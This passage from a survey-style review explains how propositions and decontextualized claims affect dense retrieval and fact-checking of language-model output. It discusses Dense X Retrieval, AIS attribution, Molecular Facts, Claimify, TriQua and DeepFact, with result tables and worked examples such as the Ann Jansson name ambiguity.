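*Dense X Retrieval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) went further and indexed propositions. A proposition expresses one distinct piece of meaning, cannot be split further, and includes whatever context a reader needs to interpret it. The paper cites Choi et al. (2021) for the requirement to include context. In its example, a passage on the Leaning Tower of Pisa yields three propositions, which give the tower's angle before restoration, its angle now and its horizontal displacement. "The tower" becomes "the Leaning Tower of Pisa". Propositions resemble the atomic claims used in fact-checking.

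Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 split 42,000 passages into propositions, fine-tuned the smaller Flan-T5-large on the results, and ran it over English Wikipedia. This turned 41 million passages into 257 million propositions averaging 11 words each. When they checked 445 of these by hand, 1.3% were not fully supported by the passage and 3.1% did not stand alone.

They then tested four dense retrievers, models that turn questions and texts into vectors and match the closest ones. The table gives the percentage of questions for which one of the top five passages contained the answer, averaged over five question-answering datasets. When the retrievers searched sentences or propositions, each passage was ranked by its best-matching sentence or proposition.

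| Retriever | Passages | Sentences | Propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 34.3 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Contriever | 43.0 | 47.3 | 52.7 |
| DPR | 57.3 | 59.2 | 59.9 |
| GTR | 65.2 | 66.7 | 68.0 |

The gains are large for SimCSE and Contriever, which were not trained on labeled pairs of questions and passages, and small for the two retrievers that were. But DPR, one of those two, improved from 47.5 to 59.4 on EntityQuestions, a dataset it was not trained on, which has many questions about obscure people and things. On Natural Questions, which it was trained on, it fell from 66.0 to 65.4.

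Unlike Choi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also had models answer the questions. LLaMA-2-7B, given 500 tokens of retrieved text, answered 2.7 to 4.1 percentage points more questions correctly with propositions than with passages. But propositions are both shorter and more self-contained than sentences. The experiment did not include equally short units without the added context, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from decontextualization.

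*PropRAG* (Wang, 2025) uses propositions to answer questions that take several steps. It links propositions that mention the same entity and searches for a chain of them that fits the question. On MuSiQue, a dataset of such questions, its recall within the top five passages was 77.3%, higher than that of a system that stored facts as subject-predicate-object triples. Wang argues that triples lose the conditions attached to a fact, and gives the example of a drug that shrank tumors only in patients under 50 with a particular mutation. Wang derives three propositions from this example, but the restrictions appear only in the second and third. The first is simply that the drug significantly reduced tumor size in Phase 2 trials. Someone who retrieved only that proposition would be misled, even though it names everything it refers to.

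### Where self-contained units didn't help

*Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results. It compared six ways of splitting documents on six search collections, and propositions had the lowest average score with all four embedding models tested. With one of them, Jina-v3, propositions averaged 0.389 on nDCG@10, which scores the quality of the top ten results from 0 to 1, while plain paragraphs averaged 0.495.

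Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose questions mostly asked for one fact. The gap was wide on ArguAna (0.293 versus 0.433), where the query is an entire argument and the aim is to find a counterargument. It was much smaller on SciFact (0.692 versus 0.725), where each query is a single scientific claim. A proposition can be clear and still reveal little about the topic of its source document.

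That topic can be restored without changing any words. If the embedding model processes the whole document before it is split, each unit's vector reflects the surrounding text. This raised the propositions' average with Jina-v3 to 0.479, nearly level with paragraphs. However, it made the same model worse at finding a passage within a single book, where the propositions' score fell from 0.418 to 0.346. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units from one book become harder to tell apart when their vectors all reflect its general themes.

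Another option is to put context in front of each unit. In 2024 Anthropic published a method in which a language model writes a short note explaining how each chunk fits into its document. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) tested this method on 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 scientific papers. Fixed-size chunks with these notes ranked below chunks of about the same size that followed section boundaries and had no added text.

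They also tried adding the document title and section headings, which had proved so important in the 2021 annotation pilots. Since any added text changes a chunk's vector, they also tested headings of the same form from other documents as a placebo. Real headings scored higher than the placebo on a variant of nDCG, by 0.010 on Wikipedia and 0.016 on the papers, so the content of the headings helps slightly.

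*Chunking German Legal Code* (2026), which compares 21 strategies on 525 legal questions, supports the same conclusion. Whole subsections and sections had the best recall in the top ten results, at 0.47 and 0.46. Sentences and propositions came next, and chunks with added context did clearly worse than sections. Rewriting is therefore a good choice for search when people ask for single facts, especially about obscure subjects. For other searches, paragraphs and sections need less processing and often work better.

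### Does the source support the sentence?

A sentence that stands alone is also easier to check against a source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) introduces a framework for such checks called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Matthew Lamm, Michael Collins and Dipanjan Das worked on both this paper and the decontextualization paper.

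In their main example, a user asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album and learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the chatbot replies "he was 25 years old". A reader can't check that reply without knowing who "he" is and which moment it refers to, but can check its explicature, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

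Rashkin and colleagues call this explicature a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that is interpretable once a time t has been specified. "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't qualify, because it has a name but no indication of when. A sentence s, said in a conversation at time t, is attributable if:

1. the system provides a source P along with s;
2. s is interpretable in its context;
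3. the explicature of s is a standalone proposition;
4. a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s", with the explicature in place of s and read relative to t.

A Wikipedia paragraph passes this test if it gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, even though the hearer has to work out his age from the dates. The test covers only support, so even if the paragraph were wrong, the reply would still be attributable to it.

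Choi and colleagues assumed a fixed time of reading but did not record it. Here that time is part of what the hearer judges. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition, and a source that dates his death to November 2001 supports it at t = 2021 but not at t = 2010.

Raters apply the definition in two steps. They first see the system's output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and judge whether they can interpret the whole output. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because people who can see it tend to fill in what the output leaves unclear. If the output passes, raters see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the output. The rewritten sentence about England's quarter-finals would pass the first step but should fail the second, because the paragraph it came from mentions the fourth place in 2018.

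Raters judged 10% of summaries made of sentences copied from news articles to be uninterpretable, but found 99.4% of the rest fully supported. Decontextualization is meant to repair the uninterpretable ones.

AIS raters work out what a sentence means in context, but they don't have to write it down. This avoids the problem that different people may write different valid rewrites, but it leaves no record of how each rater understood the sentence. Krippendorff's alpha on four datasets was 0.69 to 0.79 for the support judgment and 0.46 to 0.91 for interpretability. The 2021 crowd annotators reached a kappa of 0.30 on feasibility, but they were answering a different question, and the nine AIS raters were full-time staff trained over several rounds.

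The raters agreed less well with experts. Two of the authors rated 50 of the news summaries, and their agreement with the raters on interpretability was no better than chance (alpha −0.04). The experts were stricter about vague wording.

Many disagreements about whether a source supported a chatbot's answer came from names. One answer says that John Mayer created the Back to You fund in 2002, while the source passage says that "mayer" did. The raters accepted the answer as supported, but the experts did not, because the two names might not refer to the same person. The doubt is slight, since the passage later mentions auctions of "john mayer items". But a source passage is also an excerpt, and it can be as unclear out of context as the answer.

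## How much context does a claim need before it can be fact-checked?

Language models write long answers that mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on a whole answer is not very informative. Many fact-checking systems instead use decompose-then-verify. A model splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The system searches for evidence on every claim, a model judges whether the evidence supports it, and the answer's score is the share of claims that are supported. FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring biographies, pioneered this approach. If 24 of a biography's 30 claims are supported, it scores 80%.

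Splitting a text into claims brings back the problem decontextualization is meant to solve. One claim from a biography might be "He was a director", which nobody can check without knowing who he was. Adding a name doesn't always help. Suppose a model generates a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson containing the false claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A search may find another Ann Jansson who did win one, and the system will then mark the false claim as true.

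### Specific enough, but no more

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use the Jansson example to argue that a claim can be too atomic. They propose a slightly larger unit, the molecular fact, which has to meet two criteria. The first is decontextuality, which they equate with Definition 1 from 2021 but apply more strictly, since replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough if the name fits two people. The second is minimality. Among the rewrites that meet the first criterion, the system should choose the one that the most documents fully support. If M is the set of those rewrites and E(m) is the set of documents that support every part of rewrite m, the best choice is

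m* = argmax |E(m)|, for m in M.

"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" does well by this standard. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF also identifies her, but many documents about her leave out her date of birth, so they no longer support the whole claim. The background that the 2021 annotators could add for readability, such as Darwin's nationality, causes the same problem for fact-checking.

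Minimality is less helpful for false claims, which a fact-checker most needs to catch. If no document supports a claim in any wording, E(m) is empty for every rewrite, so the criterion can't be used to choose between them. A system also has to write the claim before it knows what documents exist. Gunjal and Durrett's method therefore only approximates minimality. It prompts GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether several people share the name in the claim and, if so, whether profession, birth year or location would tell them apart. A second prompt adds that detail where it is needed, as it is for "Charles Osgood" but not for "Julius Robert Oppenheimer".

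Their first experiment measured the harm from adding too much context. They started from 812 claims in ChatGPT answers and rewrote the atomic claims with two prompts, a simple one and a more restrictive one from SAFE, a 2024 system that checks claims with Google Search. Some rewrites added a second fact. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album, which adds that the album is a compilation. For each of these rewrites, a model wrote an article that supported the rest of the answer but omitted the extra fact. If a checking model accepted the original claim and rejected the rewrite, the added words probably caused the rejection.

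Gunjal and Durrett then excluded cases where the addition was necessary, such as "In the US" before a statement about the April 15 tax deadline. That left 1.7% of claims for SAFE's prompt and 9.6% for the simple one. Because the articles deliberately left out the extra fact, these figures measure how many claims are vulnerable, not how many would fail in a real search. Even a low rate could affect several claims in a biography, which can contain dozens.

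The second experiment tested the opposite fault, adding too little context. It used 726 claims from model-written biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. The checker received Wikipedia pages about all the namesakes. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page.

| Claims | Accuracy | On supported claims | On unsupported claims | Average words | Judged minimal (25 claims) |
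|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 | – |
| SAFE rewriting | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 | 24% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 | 52% |
| Simple rewriting | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 | 16% |

All three kinds of rewriting helped. Simple rewriting was the most accurate overall, although it produced the fewest minimal claims. Judging from the percentages, the test had 610 supported and 116 unsupported claims, so simple rewriting led molecular facts by 11 claims overall, but molecular facts caught 6 more of the unsupported ones. Extra detail probably did little harm to accuracy in this test, because the evidence was each person's own Wikipedia page, which is likely to contain whatever the rewrite added. SAFE's rewrites were short, but 76% of a sample of 25 were still ambiguous. Every method let through more than 60% of the unsupported claims, so missing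 context was far from the only difficulty.

Extraction can also remove conditions that a claim depends on. In *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from model answers and found 12.68% incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 51% had lost a condition and 38% had an ambiguous entity. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the original answer's condition that demand for gold jewelry disappears. Gunjal and Durrett's method would probably leave that claim unchanged, because it looks for ambiguity in a single name.

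These faults may matter less in some recent systems. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking veterinary answers, examined how a model had split 120 segments of text and found problems in 11, of which only two were unresolved references. Correcting all 11 changed the scores by 0.006 on average across the sample.

### When splitting and rewriting conflict

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) points out that splitting a text and decontextualizing its claims have conflicting purposes, because splitting isolates single facts while decontextualization puts information back in. Earlier research had studied the two steps separately, but not how they interact in a complete system.

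Adding context to a claim can make it unclear what the checker should verify. For example, a checker may reject "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal" because her profession is wrong, even if she did win a medal. Wanner and colleagues propose keeping the claim short and giving the checker its context separately. The checker uses the context to work out whom the claim is about, but gives a verdict only on the claim.

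### Does the missing context change the verdict?

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson of Microsoft Research argue that asking people whether a claim stands alone produces subjective judgments that don't show whether the claim is suitable for fact-checking. Their first example is a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks self-contained. But a search might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and a fact-checking system would then call the claim false, even though nothing contradicts the original sentence.

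In the second example, the claim is that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. Only the US Supreme Court fits this description, so a fact-checker can check the claim without the court's name.

Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether the missing context affects the outcome:

1. A model writes the fullest version of the claim, with as much context as possible.
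2. The system searches for evidence on the claim and on the fuller version separately.
3. A model judges whether each has support in its own evidence. If the original claim does, the model also judges whether that evidence supports the fuller version.

An outcome is undesirable if the short and fuller versions of a claim get different verdicts, or if both have support but the evidence for the short one doesn't support the fuller one. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" might come from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A page about a John Miller who designs buildings would support the short claim but not the fuller one.

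Metropolitansky and Larson also built Claimify, an extraction method that doesn't have to interpret every sentence. Before splitting a sentence into claims, it uses a model to assess whether readers who saw the question and the surrounding text would probably agree on the sentence's meaning. If they wouldn't, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it. One such sentence credits quantum mechanics and electron shell theory to Niels Bohr, Erwin Schrödinger and others without making clear who worked on which. Molecular Facts, by contrast, has to choose an interpretation, using information the model learned in training. Metropolitansky and Larson say this risks introducing errors.

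When Claimify declines a sentence, it drops the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. The loss of information seems modest, however. Claimify's claims covered 87.6% of the verifiable information in the sentences analyzed, about the same as SAFE's 87.4%.

On answers from Microsoft Copilot, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had a desirable outcome with Google Search, compared with 78.2% to 78.4% for three other methods. With Bing, the figures were 80.5% for Claimify and 78.6% to 79.3% for the others, and Claimify's lead over the next-best method, VeriScore, was not statistically significant. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and is designed to keep the details that limit them, such as dates and places. The differences are small, and the measure comes from the Claimify paper itself.

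The gap is smaller still if one counts only the claims whose verdict differed from that of their fuller version. With Google, these made up 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 11.9% to 13.0% of the other methods'. The short claim may have lacked something important, but the fuller version can also fail because it includes a detail that no source mentions, which minimality is supposed to prevent.

Human labels provide a more direct test. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decontextualize a sentence before splitting it, or to answer that the sentence cannot be decontextualized. They rewarded the model for claims that led to the correct verdict, for correct formatting and for claim quality. Across six test settings, its macro-F1, which weights supported and unsupported claims equally,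 was 71.75%, compared with 69.76% for VeriScore's prompt with the same underlying model. This modest improvement reflects the whole training method, not just the handling of context.

### Context as a separate part of the claim

*TriQua* instead stores context as separate qualifiers. Take the statement that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments. *TriQua* represents this as a core triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion. The checker receives all three parts together and marks any that the evidence doesn't support. If only the year is wrong, the statement gets two points out of three, whereas a system that treats it as one claim would give it zero.

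This makes errors easier to locate, but the partial credit is debatable. A population figure is true only of a particular time, so "64.5 million" may not deserve a point when the year is wrong.

With all five models tested, TriQua's scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies were closer to human scores than VeriScore's were. However, each human score was the share of atomic facts that were supported, which may favor a method that also counts small pieces.

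Two model judges rated 94% to 98% of TriQua's claims self-contained, and 97% to 99% of VeriScore's. But splitting short claims didn't improve the verdicts. On ClearFacts, a collection of 1,590 claims that come with evidence, checking each claim whole gave a higher overall F1 score than splitting it with TriQua, VeriScore or a third method, for every model tested. The lead over TriQua ranged from 0.3 to 4.1 points.

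One reason is that a claim fails if any of its parts fails. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true parts, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 14% of true claims with three parts (1 − 0.95³). But some of the apparent errors were legitimate objections. The researchers examined 50 claims that TriQua had rejected but that were "supported" according to both the dataset's label and the whole-claim check. Of these, 23 were flawed, for instance because they overstated the evidence, and TriQua had been too strict on another 20.

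The test also favored checking claims whole, because the claims were short and no search was needed. Splitting might help more with a long answer that makes many statements, since a checker can search for evidence on each part separately.

### Rewriting the claim or passing the context alongside

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, check long research reports written by AI agents without splitting the sentences. Their checker receives each sentence unchanged, along with the full report. This avoids errors from imperfect claim extraction. If any part of a sentence lacks support, the whole sentence counts as unsupported, so the verdict alone doesn't show which part is unsupported.

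With GPT-4.1, the checker reached 83.4% accuracy, while four older claim-checking pipelines reached 52.5% to 58.5%. Huang and colleagues also made the search much more thorough, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. Their checker generates follow-up questions about each document and can search again if the evidence is insufficient, whereas the older systems mostly match claims against short snippets.

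The strongest reason to rewrite a claim is search, because a search engine receives only the query. "He was a director" needs a name before it can retrieve anything useful. A rewrite also records how the system interpreted the claim, so a person can inspect the interpretation. But when the claim is checked against the evidence, the added words can become additional facts to prove. Giving the checker the original claim along with its context avoids this, although the checker then has more to read and must keep the claim separate from the surrounding text.

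For the verdict, whether context belongs in the claim seems to depend on whether leaving it out would change what makes the claim true. "The Swedish footballer" only identifies Ann Jansson, so it can stay beside the claim. The prediction about the gold price applies only if demand for gold jewelry drops, so that condition belongs in the claim, as does the podcast in the John Smith example. A system could therefore search with a fully rewritten claim, then judge a shorter one that keeps its conditions, with the identifying details beside it.
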